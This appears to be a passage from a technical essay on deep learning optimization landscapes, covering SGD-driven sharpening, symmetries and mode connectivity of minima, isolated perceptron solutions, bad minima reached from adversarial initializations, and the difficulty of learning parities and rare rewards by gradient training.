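where $g_B$ is the gradient of a single batch. At a minimum of the full loss the gradients of the batches cancel one another, but if the labels are noisy they aren't individually zero. Among equally good minima, SGD should therefore favour those where the batch gradients fluctuate least.

Fluctuation and curvature both depend on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all the curvatures, counts every output equally, but the fluctuation gives more weight to outputs with noisier labels. When all outputs have equally noisy labels, the two measures rank the minima in the same order, so SGD picks the flattest. An output with nearly clean labels adds little to the fluctuation even when the loss is sharp in its weights, so SGD can settle on a sharp solution for that output.

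Xu and colleagues solved this exactly for deep linear networks. In a two-layer network that must copy two inputs to two outputs, the flattest solution has a Hessian trace of 8. If the label noise on one output has 10 times the standard deviation of the noise on the other, their formula gives a trace of 18.7, and at 100 times it gives about 146. The trace grows without limit as the imbalance increases, even though the flattest solution is still available and fits the data just as well.

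In one experiment, a linear network sharpened under SGD but stopped sharpening after a switch to full-batch gradient descent, which confirms that batch noise was causing the sharpening. The effect of uneven label noise also appeared in multilayer networks, recurrent networks and transformers, but it levelled off at extreme imbalances because training would have needed far longer to reach the sharpest solutions.

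Xu and colleagues suggest that this could help explain sharpening in language models. Words like "the" are often easy to predict, while nouns and verbs are much harder, so the noise differs greatly between outputs. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it on real text. Their theory also covers only small learning rates. They warn that large learning rates might suppress the preference for sharpness, and the theory can't account for the edge of stability.

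Even so, the result weakens the volume argument. Someone who accepts that the learning rate allows many sharp minima can no longer assume that SGD's noise will keep training out of them, because that depends on the data, and real data seldom has equal noise on every output.

### Curvature in language models

Until recently, most measurements of sharpness came from networks with about 10 million weights or fewer, because finding the largest eigenvalue takes a lot of computation. Kalra and colleagues instead measure the *critical sharpness*, $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the learning rate at which the optimizer's next step would start to raise the loss. They find $\eta_c$ by lengthening or shortening that step, which takes only five or six evaluations of the loss.

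Critical sharpness measures curvature along the step. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, this makes it a weighted average of all the curvatures, so it can't exceed the largest one (the sharpness) but can be much smaller. In earlier work on small networks, Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) found that steps up to 20 times longer than the limit implied by the sharpness could still lower the loss.

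They examined the stability limit most closely in a language model with about 100 million weights, trained with AdamW on educational web text. The learning rate rose, stayed constant and then fell, and they repeated the run with three different peak rates. The preconditioned sharpness dropped as the learning rate rose, stayed at the theoretical limit through the constant phase, and climbed again when the learning rate fell. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at a somewhat lower level. So in a model of this size, the limit is tight for most of pretraining and loosens at the end.

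They also measured saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model with 7 billion weights. Its critical sharpness fell quickly at the start and then rose through the rest of pretraining. By the end of that stage, the schedule had lowered the learning rate to about a fifth of its peak, which raises the limit about fivefold. In the next stage, a shorter one on selected text, the learning rate fell to zero and the critical sharpness rose further.

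This shows progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but not how close OLMo-2 was to its limit. The limit depends on the batch size and on Adam's record of past gradients. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones and had to reconstruct that record.

A solution that is too sharp for the peak learning rate may become stable when the rate decays at the end of the run, and the measurements show that training does move into sharper regions as the sharpness limit rises. By then, however, the steps are short and training has already spent most of its time elsewhere, so the sharp solutions it can still reach are probably those close to the region that the earlier, larger steps led to.

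### Reinforcement learning at a low learning rate

Reinforcement learning on language models often uses a much lower learning rate than pretraining, and values around $10^{-6}$ are common. At $10^{-6}$, the full-batch limit for AdamW is about 38 million, compared with 127,000 at $3\times10^{-4}$. If noisy batches affect Adam's momentum as they affect ordinary momentum, the limit would be closer to $2/\eta$, or 2 million, which is still 300 times the corresponding limit at the pretraining rate.

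The extra sharpness this permits depends on the gradients. Reinforcement learning estimates them from a limited number of sampled answers, so they can be very noisy, and their typical size may differ from that in pretraining. Both change the preconditioned curvature along with the limit, so the factor of 300 is only a rough guide. But the curvature would have to rise by a similar factor before the limit became as tight as in pretraining, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* suggests that runs with such low learning rates may end long before their sharpness gets near the limit.

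The curvature of the old loss doesn't keep the weights from moving away either, once developers train on something new. Kalra and colleagues continued training OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of its original text and mathematics, and measured how large a step on the mixture could be before the loss on the original text rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the original loss was about ten times as sharp along these steps as the losses on the other tasks they tested. The runs that did best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally used learning rates high enough to raise the original loss. These runs left its low-loss region and lost accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The study used ordinary next-word training, but the same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. The stability limit depends on the objective in use, so it can't keep a model near solutions that were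 good under a previous objective.

A low learning rate limits how far the weights can travel. Adam usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so 1,000 steps at $10^{-6}$ can move a weight by roughly 0.001. Training could therefore fail to reach a distant solution, however flat, but still reach a very sharp one close to the starting point.

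## Are the optima of neural networks ever isolated points?

How far training has to travel depends partly on the shape of the set of solutions. A typical function of a million variables has isolated minima. The slope at a minimum is zero in every direction, which gives a million equations in a million unknowns, and such systems usually have isolated solutions. The loss of a large neural network is unusual because the data often leave many weights undetermined and many settings of the weights compute the same function.

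### Counting equations

The two-weight network multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$. A single training example, "1 gives 1", requires $w_1w_2 = 1$. That is one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a curve. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a general version of this. If a network with $d$ weights fits $n$ examples exactly, and $d$ is larger than $n$, each example usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions, which leaves

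$$d - n$$

A million weights and 50,000 examples leave 950,000 dimensions. At these solutions, the Hessian has 50,000 positive eigenvalues and 950,000 zeros.

The result can fail for datasets whose equations interfere with one another, but an arbitrarily small change to the labels fixes this. The proof also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ordinary ReLUs, and a network that can fit the data exactly. Cooper shows that a feedforward network can do so if its last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples.

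The count also assumes one output per example. If the network must match ten targets per example, the same million weights have 500,000 dimensions left. With 1,000 targets per example, there are 50 million equations for a million weights, so the theorem no longer applies. For very wide networks, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) shows that even local minima that fit the data imperfectly can't be isolated.

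Language models usually have fewer weights than conditions to meet. A model with 7 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) has more than 140 conditions per weight. It can't meet them all, because the same opening words continue differently in different texts. The usual loss, cross-entropy, would also reach zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of exactly 1, which no finite weights can do. The best weights therefore don't solve Cooper's equations, so her theorem can't rule out that they are isolated points.

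### Symmetries that more data can't remove

Suppose the two-weight network gets a second example, "2 gives 3". No product fits both examples, and the squared error is lowest when the product is 1.4. But every pair of weights whose product is 1.4 gives the same error, so the minima still form a curve. Gan notes that when a loss depends only on the product of two weights, a single best product corresponds to a hyperbola of minima.

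The optima still form a curve because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, whatever the data. A ReLU network allows one such rescaling for each hidden unit.

Attention gives a minimum far more directions in which to extend, because one can insert any invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse between two paired weight matrices without changing their product. One such pair produces the query and key vectors, which an attention head multiplies together to determine how strongly one token should affect another. In a head of size 128, $M$ has $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ entries that can all vary independently near any starting point, so a minimum extends in about 16,384 directions. The same applies to the head's value and output matrices, which adds another 16,384.

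Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that position encoding can reduce these numbers. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. $M$ must then leave the effect of these rotations unchanged. If each pair rotates at its own speed, $M$ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately, which gives two numbers for each of 64 pairs, or 128 dimensions instead of 16,384. The encoding doesn't affect the value and output matrices, so their count stays the same.

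Rotating the vectors that pass from layer to layer in a transformer also leaves its output unchanged, as long as every layer's weights are adjusted to match. For vectors of length 4,096, the set of these rotations has about 8.4 million dimensions.

Apart from special cases such as all-zero weights, these symmetries apply to every setting of the weights, including solutions that training has never found. If some setting of a transformer's weights would produce molecular smiley faces, a continuous family of other settings would produce exactly the same ones.

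Not every network has continuous symmetries. In a layer that uses GELU or tanh, two smooth activation functions, you can reorder the units without changing the layer's output, but you can't rescale or mix them, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025). Reordering jumps between equivalent weight settings without passing through others in between. A plain tanh network with more training examples than weights can therefore have strictly isolated minima, though each has many equivalent copies elsewhere.

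### What weight decay leaves

Developers often use weight decay, which one can treat as adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Networks that compute the same function may then have different losses, so some of the symmetries disappear.

In the two-weight network with a target of 1 and $\gamma = 0.01$, the curve of minima shrinks to two points, where both weights are about 0.995 or both are about −0.995. These points are isolated in the strict sense, but they aren't narrow. The curvature is 1.98 across the old curve and 0.02 along it, so each basin is about ten times as wide along the curve as across it.

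Weight decay doesn't remove rotational symmetries, because rotations don't change the sum of squares. In the query and key matrices, weight decay determines how $M$ stretches but not how it rotates. Rotations in 128 dimensions have $128 \times 127/2 = 8{,}128$ degrees of freedom, so about half of the original 16,384 dimensions remain. With rotary encoding, 64 of the original 128 remain, one rotation for each pair of coordinates. A transformer trained with weight decay therefore still has no strictly isolated minima, apart from the special cases. A plain ReLU network can have them, because its symmetries only rescale the weights.

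(AdamW applies weight decay separately from its adaptive steps, so it needn't settle exactly at a minimum of the penalized loss. The symmetries of the penalized loss are the same either way.)

### Paths between separately trained networks

We can't tell from the flat directions at one solution whether it connects to another solution far away. Researchers test this by training two networks separately and looking for a path between them where the loss stays low. The existence of such paths is called mode connectivity.

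Extra units make such paths easier to find. In the two-weight network with a target of 1, both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are solutions, but every path between them passes through a point where $w_1 = 0$, the output is zero and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. With a second hidden unit, the network multiplies its input by $u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$. Suppose both layers have the weights $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. As $\theta$ increases from 0° to 180°, the weights in each layer go from $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$. The second unit compensates while the first changes sign, so the network always multiplies its input by $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ and the loss stays at zero.

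According to *Model Merging* (2026), Freeman and Bruna found something similar in theory, showing that the low-loss region of ReLU networks with one hidden layer is asymptotically connected. In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found curved low-loss paths between networks that started from different random weights. The paths that *Model Merging* calls minimum energy paths were essentially flat in both training and test loss.

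Straight paths are harder to find. Researchers measure the *loss barrier* between two networks $A$ and $B$, which is how far the loss along the line between them rises above a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L\big(tA+(1-t)B\big) - tL(A) - (1-t)L(B)\Big]$$

The two-weight network has solutions at $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$. At their midpoint, the network multiplies its input by about 1.56, which gives a loss barrier of 0.16 on the straight line between them. A curved path joins them at zero loss.

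Frankle and colleagues (2020) partly trained a network, then copied it and trained each copy on the data in a different order. If the network had trained long enough before it was copied, the error barely rose along the straight line between the copies' final weights. The error usually rises a lot along the line between networks trained from different starting weights.

Much of that barrier comes from mismatched ordering. The units in a hidden layer of 512 can be arranged in about $10^{1{,}166}$ orders without changing the network's output, so averaging two networks blends units that may have unrelated functions. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks trained by SGD would have no barrier between them if their units were in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods for finding a good match, which succeeded on fairly simple networks.

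Reordering often isn't enough for transformers, so Theus and colleagues also used rotations and other symmetries. They first transformed one network so that its weights resembled the other's, then adjusted the transformation to lower the loss along the straight line between them. This produced the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models.

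Li and Shen improved the method by transforming both networks. They got barriers close to zero for language models with 160 million weights, tested on Wikipedia text. A large vision transformer stayed above 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the whole path. Li and Shen describe the barriers for models with billions of weights as small. So the evidence for straight paths is good in mid-sized transformers and less complete in large ones.

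These experiments connect one network to a transformed copy of the other. The copy computes the same function as its original, so this is enough for questions about behaviour. A continuous symmetry also provides a path from the copy back to the original, but no such path is available if the transformation reordered units or attention heads. Connecting the two networks' original weights may therefore still require a curved path.

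Researchers have also found low-loss paths outside image classification and ordinary language modelling. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports them in models that generate data and in contrastive models, which learn by comparing examples. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports a path between two networks that had learned addition modulo 97, with training loss below 0.0015 throughout. This complicates Fan and colleagues' volume measurements in modular arithmetic. They suggested that small minima might be numerous enough to have a large combined volume, but some of those apparently separate minima could be parts of one large region.

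### Solutions that training didn't find

In nearly all of these experiments, ordinary training produced both ends of the path. If extreme optima are solutions that ordinary training misses, those experiments never sampled one. Someone who always started the original two-weight network with positive weights and took small steps would end on the positive curve every time. They would find that every pair of their solutions connects, and they would never discover the other curve.

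Other optimizers can find parts of the landscape that SGD misses. In Yu and Morozov's small networks, the barriers between solutions found by a quasi-Newton method were higher than those between solutions found by SGD. Connectivity among SGD's solutions is therefore weak evidence about the whole landscape.

A connected region of optima can also contain solutions that generalize badly. Suppose a model computes $ax_1 + bx_2$ and has a single training example, in which both inputs are 1 and the target is 1. Its solutions form the line $a + b = 1$. On the new input $(1, -1)$, the solution $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives 0 and the solution $(50.5, -49.5)$ gives 100, yet moving along the line between them never raises the training loss. Large networks have many more ways to change without raising the training loss, and *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes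 most of their perfect fits as generalizing badly.

So an unwanted solution could lie in the same connected region as the intended one, with no barrier between them. Without a barrier, there is one less reason to think that training can't reach the unwanted solution. But gradient descent has no slope to follow along a path of constant loss, so it would need noise, weight decay or a change in the objective to move along one.

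### A model whose solutions really are isolated

The best theoretical support for isolated solutions comes from the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose $N$ weights can each be only −1 or 1. In the original version, the neuron has to classify a set of random patterns correctly. Each pattern requires a weighted sum to be at or above a threshold. The symmetric version, the subject of *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019), instead requires every weighted sum to be close to zero:

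$$|g_1w_1 + g_2w_2 + \dots + g_Nw_N| \le \kappa\sqrt{N}$$

Each constraint has its own random coefficients $g_i$, and $\kappa$ sets how much deviation is acceptable. Reversing the signs of all the weights turns any solution into another solution, which makes this version easier to analyse.

The difficulty depends on the number of constraints per weight, called the density. With $\kappa = 1$, large problems almost certainly have solutions up to a density of about 1.82 and almost certainly have none above it. A problem with 1,000 weights and 1,000 constraints typically has around $10^{135}$ solutions.

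Almost all solutions of the symmetric Ising perceptron are isolated. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, showed this for any positive $\kappa$ and any density below the limit. With probability approaching 1 as $N$ grows, reaching another solution from a randomly chosen one requires flipping at least some fixed fraction of the weights. Their proof assumed that a certain function has only one critical point in the relevant range, which they had checked by plotting it for many values. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, proved isolation without an unproved assumption, for coefficients that are randomly −1 or 1.

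Both proofs use a rigged version of the problem, which starts with a chosen solution and then draws constraints that it satisfies. Isolation is easier to prove there, and the rigged problem is close enough to the real one for the result to carry over. In the original perceptron, the rigged and real problems are too different for this to work. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, used a different method to prove isolation for both versions of the perceptron, at every density where solutions exist. The share of solutions that aren't isolated is at most about $e^{-c\sqrt{N}}$ for some positive constant $c$, except with a similarly small probability.

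Neighbours are so rare because changing even one weight is very likely to break a constraint. Take a symmetric problem with 10,000 weights, 5,000 constraints, $\kappa = 1$ and coefficients of −1 or 1. In a typical solution, about 70 of the weighted sums are exactly at the edge of the allowed range. Flipping one weight moves every sum up or down by 2, so it has an even chance of breaking each of those 70 constraints. The chance that it breaks none is $2^{-70}$, or about one in $10^{21}$, and there are only 10,000 weights to flip. Flipping more weights at once gives more combinations to try, but it also moves the sums further and can break more constraints. Gong and Li show that this added risk outweighs the extra combinations until the number of flips reaches a fixed fraction of $N$.

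### What discrete weights contribute

The calculation relies on weights being unable to change by less than 2. If the weights could take any value, a small enough change would still satisfy every constraint that was satisfied with a margin.

In the original perceptron with a threshold of zero, all the isolated binary solutions lie in one convex region of continuous-weight solutions. If two settings of the weights both make a sum non-negative, so does every weighted average of the two. Every point on the straight line between two binary solutions is therefore also a solution, but the points in between have some weights that are neither −1 nor 1. The binary solutions are isolated only because the model's weights are restricted to those two values.

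*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found that most solutions are still isolated when each weight can take a few values instead of only two. The result may be relevant to networks trained directly with very coarse weights, but it doesn't carry over to networks whose weights can change in tiny steps.

### Algorithms find the rare exceptions

Several simple algorithms work well, though one might expect them to fail if almost every solution is isolated. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) reports that they solve the original problem up to a maximum density of 0.69 to 0.75, depending on the algorithm, while solutions exist up to 0.833.

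Baldassi and colleagues found that these algorithms reach unusual solutions. Starting from one of them, a random walk that flipped single weights and stepped only on solutions could travel a distance proportional to $N$, and the number of nearby solutions grew exponentially with $N$. To explain this, they adapted a calculation from statistical physics to favour solutions with many neighbours. It predicted dense clusters that an ordinary count misses because they make up a tiny share of all solutions. The calculation isn't a proof, but it agreed well with the experiments. The group saw the same pattern in a larger network with binary weights that classified MNIST digits.

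Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, later proved that such clusters exist when the density is low enough. In the symmetric version, with probability approaching 1, one cluster connects some solution to its exact opposite through single-weight flips. In the original version, a cluster spans nearly that distance. They also gave an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in time proportional to $N^2$. It sets most of the weights arbitrarily, then sets the rest in blocks, choosing each block's weights by a vote among the constraints most at risk of being violated.

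Gong, Huang and colleagues (*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, 2026) showed that a large class of algorithms can't reliably find isolated solutions. They call an algorithm stable if a slight random change to the constraints barely changes its output. In the original perceptron with normally distributed coefficients, a stable algorithm gets close to a strongly isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. A stable algorithm that almost always finds some solution almost never finds an isolated one. This is because a slight change to the constraints can destroy an isolated solution or create others near it, so an algorithm whose output barely changes can't reliably track it.

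The binary perceptron supports the intuition that a well-behaved training method won't find isolated solutions. But premise 1 of the volume argument fails here if one measures volume by counting solutions, because the successful algorithms end up in an exponentially small minority of them. One can predict whether training will reach a solution far better from its neighbours than from how common its kind is. The clustered solutions that Baldassi and colleagues describe also generalize better than typical ones, which fits Pakman and colleagues' finding that gradient descent on binary networks generalizes better than random sampling.

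### Which kind of isolation remains

In large networks with continuous weights, extreme optima are therefore unlikely to be isolated in the strict sense. Strict isolation, as in the two-weight network with weight decay, needn't make a solution hard to reach. Optima can still be isolated in looser senses, since high loss can separate a region of solutions from others even if the region extends in millions of dimensions.

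A set of solutions can also have a tiny volume despite its many flat directions. For the earlier network with a million weights and 50,000 examples, suppose two sets of solutions extend equally far in the 950,000 free directions. If the loss rises quickly enough to make one set ten times narrower than the other in each of the remaining 50,000 directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of $10^{50{,}000}$, even though neither set contains an isolated point.

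## Can training reach a small region that the objective rewards?

An extreme optimum that scores unusually well on the training objective has a lower loss than ordinary solutions, so the gradient may lead to it even if it occupies a tiny region. If training instead picked at random among solutions that fit the data equally well, it would almost never pick one from a set $10^{50{,}000}$ times smaller than the alternative.

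The volume experiments compare networks with about the same training loss, so they don't cover small regions with lower loss. Scherlis and Belrose describe volume as the main influence on which networks training produces "other than the loss", but not everyone includes that condition. *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2024), for example, states that a larger volume implies a higher probability of SGD hitting a minimum. That is a reasonable guess when two solutions have the same loss. When one has a lower loss, we also need to know whether the loss falls along the way to it.

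### A pit on a slope and a pit in a plain

Imagine a 100-dimensional landscape where all the best solutions lie in a round pit of radius 0.01. Training starts at a random point within distance 1 of the pit's centre.

Suppose the loss is constant outside the pit. The gradient there is zero, so training reaches the pit only if it starts inside, which has probability $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$. Now suppose the loss slopes gently down to the pit from every side. Gradient descent then reaches the pit from every starting point, provided its steps are too short to jump across and the pit isn't too sharp for the learning rate. The pit has the same volume in both landscapes, but its basin of attraction is $10^{200}$ times larger in the second.

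A bowl-shaped loss has a milder version of this mismatch. *Why Deep Learning Generalizes* (2022) points out that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional sphere is near its edge. In 1,000 dimensions, the points less than halfway out from the centre make up about one part in $10^{301}$ of the volume. A random start will almost never land in that inner region, but gradient descent still reaches it, just as ordinary training reached Pythia 31M's tiny region.

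Without noise, the chance that training reaches a small region depends on the size of the region's basin of attraction. Cooper (2018), in *Gradient descent in some simple settings*, tested this on a one-dimensional function with two kinds of well, equally deep, with one kind half as wide as the other. With tiny steps and no noise, runs ended in narrow wells 0.503 times as often as in wide ones. Adding random noise to each step lowered the ratio to 0.43, and more noise lowered it to 0.25.

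Cooper also tried a line where some wells were about three times as deep as the others and had somewhat wider basins. Without noise, runs ended in shallow wells 0.73 times as often as in deep ones. The noise level that had given a ratio of 0.43 on the first line reduced this ratio to 0.0003, so a difference in loss mattered far more than a twofold difference in width. But with over three times as much noise, the ratio rose again to 0.58.

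A one-dimensional example can't show how differences in width multiply across dimensions. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) argues that in many dimensions SGD tends to end in wide minima even if their training error is higher. Its analysis holds the amount of data per weight fixed, so the advantage of width never becomes negligible. In the free energy formula, a better score eventually outweighs width as data accumulate on a fixed network. Both assume training can reach whichever region best balances loss and volume, so we still need to know whether a slope leads to the small region.

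### Leading SGD to a bad solution

Gradient descent easily found Huang and colleagues' poisoned networks once the loss rewarded wrong answers, despite the networks' small volumes. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) got a similar result by keeping the final objective and changing only where training started.

They made several copies of each training image, blacked out a random subset of pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorized as many of these labels as it could, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the correct labels. Constructing this starting point required the images but not their true labels.

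They tested four architectures on four image collections. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10% right, ResNet18 gave these results:

| Method for the final training | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| SGD with a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| SGD with data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| SGD with momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
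| SGD with all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

(Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images.)

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case, so the networks with 56.0% and 84.8% test accuracy fit the training images about equally well. Their test accuracy differed because training started from different points. In other experiments, the random labels lowered plain SGD's test accuracy by up to 40 points.

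Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, as a multiple of the size of the final weights. Plain SGD moved ResNet18 by 0.87 to fit the random labels, but only by another 0.21 to fit the correct ones. With all three techniques, the second distance was 12.4, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an escape from the bad region. But much of that distance must be shrinkage, because the weights can move that far only if they started at least 11.4 times as large as they ended.

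The weight penalty and the augmentation both change the objective. A network that has memorized random labels tends to have large weights and may misclassify an image when it is flipped, so it no longer scores as well as a simpler network. Momentum doesn't change the objective, but by itself it repaired almost all the damage to ResNet18, possibly because it makes the effective steps about ten times as long. Liu and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

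This result limits what we can infer from volumes weighted by the initialization distribution, because those volumes describe training that starts from random weights, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts from weights that earlier training produced. Regularization gives some protection against a bad start, but only if it penalizes the unwanted solution more than the intended one. A weight penalty won't remove a network that pursues the wrong objective if its weights are no larger than the intended network would need.

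### A target with no slope

Gradient training misses some solutions that would score far better than the ones it finds. The best-studied examples are parities. The parity of a set of bits is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. In these problems, a network trains on random inputs labeled with the parity of a secret subset of $d$ input bits, and it has to learn the rule from those examples.

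If a network computes the parity of the right bits plus one wrong one, its answers match the labels exactly half the time, so a nearly correct choice of bits is no better than random guessing.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to compute any of these parities. The task got harder as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

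The reason is that the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct. With squared error, the labels affect the gradient for a weight only through the correlation between the target $h$ and a function $g$ that describes how the output responds to that weight. There are $2^d$ possible parities, and no two of them correlate. The squared correlations of $g$ with all of them can't add up to more than the average square of $g$:

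$$\sum_h \big(\text{average of } g(x)\,h(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \text{average of } g(x)^2$$

So for a typical parity, the squared correlation is at most $1/2^d$ of the total. At 30 bits that is about one part in a billion, so distinguishing the signal from sampling noise would take roughly a billion examples per step. The argument doesn't depend on the architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help.

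*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this to any collection of possible targets that are almost pairwise independent, unless someone carefully tunes the input distribution. That exception matters because different training data can create a slope where there was none.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a network with one more hidden unit than there are relevant bits can compute the parity exactly, with modest weights. Gaussian elimination can also find those bits from a number of examples proportional to $d$, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

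The 2017 argument averages over all possible parities, so it doesn't explain why networks also fail on one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir proved that noisy gradient descent on a ReLU network with one hidden layer fails on any fixed parity of enough bits. The gradients are so small in most places that the weights move almost as in a random walk, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity. The proof uses an unusually simple loss, and at ordinary settings it guarantees failure only for parities of hundreds of bits or more, while training in practice fails at about 30.

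These results don't rule out every kind of gradient training. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can learn parities in polynomial time from a carefully constructed initialization that contains no information about which parity is correct. The network in effect simulates another algorithm, so the method has little practical use, but it shows how much depends on the starting point. The usual theory of such failures covers algorithms that see only noisy averages over the data, and Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, argue that it is only a heuristic guide to SGD. They give a problem where SGD needs far fewer examples than the theory predicts.

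### A faint slope

The task becomes feasible if only a few bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network to find the parity of $k$ bits out of $n$, with $n$ up to 30 and $k$ up to 4. For nearly every combination of architecture, batch size and initialization, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of runs succeeded within 100,000 steps.

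Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply. Two results suggest that training wasn't a blind search that ended in a lucky guess, even though the accuracy curve looks like one. None of a million runs succeeded near the start, whereas blind search would have succeeded early in some of them. Repeated runs from the same starting weights also took similar times, even with different random examples.

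Barak and colleagues found a slight slope instead. In the simplest version of their analysis, the gradient is slightly larger for the weights of relevant bits than for the others. The difference shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With $n = 30$ bits, that is 900 examples for a parity of $k = 3$ bits, 27,000 for 4 and about 20 trillion for 10. Training gradually amplifies the relevant weights, starting long before the accuracy changes.

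A forecast based on volume would have been wrong here. According to Barak and colleagues, the probability that a random network correlates noticeably with a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with $n$. Training time on small problems grew only as a power of $n$, although the exponent rose with $n$. When some labels are wrong, no known algorithm does fundamentally better than gradient descent, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025).

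More resources can make up for a weak gradient. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) found in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that learning a sparse parity from a fixed dataset takes a large model, many examples, many steps or luck. Extra width helps because each additional neuron is another chance to start with weights that suit the task. A larger network may therefore find a solution that small networks never find.

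Intermediate steps in the target make a much bigger difference. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a target's *leap*, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network must discover at once. They conjecture that the time to learn a target from $d$ inputs grows as

$$d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$$

and prove a version for some functions and networks. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each 1 or −1. The product of ten of them is a parity with a leap of 10, so learning it would take about $10^{20}$ units of time. Now add the first input, the product of the first two, the product of the first three and so on up to all ten. The leap is 1, because each term introduces one new input, and the time falls to about 10,000. The final product is as complicated as before, but the objective now rewards each step towards it.

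### When the reward is rare

Reinforcement learning makes the plain easy to see, because a system can only learn from behaviour that it tries. Suppose a policy produces some rewarded behaviour once in a million attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in $M$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^M$$

which is about 9.5% for 100,000 attempts. A 95% chance takes about 3 million.

Until the behaviour appears, the reward for it has no effect on training. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group fails, none scores above the average and the gradient is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

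Averaging over endless attempts wouldn't remove the difficulty. Suppose one weight controls the probability $p$ of the behaviour through the usual S-shaped curve, and success earns a reward of 1. With exact gradients and small steps,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx p^2 \quad\text{while } p \text{ is small}$$

so the time before $p$ takes off is about $1/p$. That is a million units of time from a probability of one in a million, but only 100 from one in a hundred. The behaviour has a slope leading to it in both cases, and the difference is how steep the slope is at the start.

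Pretraining can make a rare behaviour more likely before reinforcement learning begins. If imitating human text raises the behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand per attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 attempts rises from 9.5% to 99.995%. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with the parity of 50 bits, well beyond the point where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' networks failed. A transformer first learned to imitate a mixture of short answers and long, worked-out ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then raised its accuracy above what imitation alone achieved. Presumably the model already wrote out the steps some of the time, so the reward could reinforce that behaviour.

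Rewards for intermediate steps can have a similar effect. If a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) make success more likely by showing the model most of a correct solution and asking it to finish. They show less of the solution as the model improves. In the ideal case, one search that succeeds with probability $p^n$ becomes $n$ searches that each succeed with probability about $p$.

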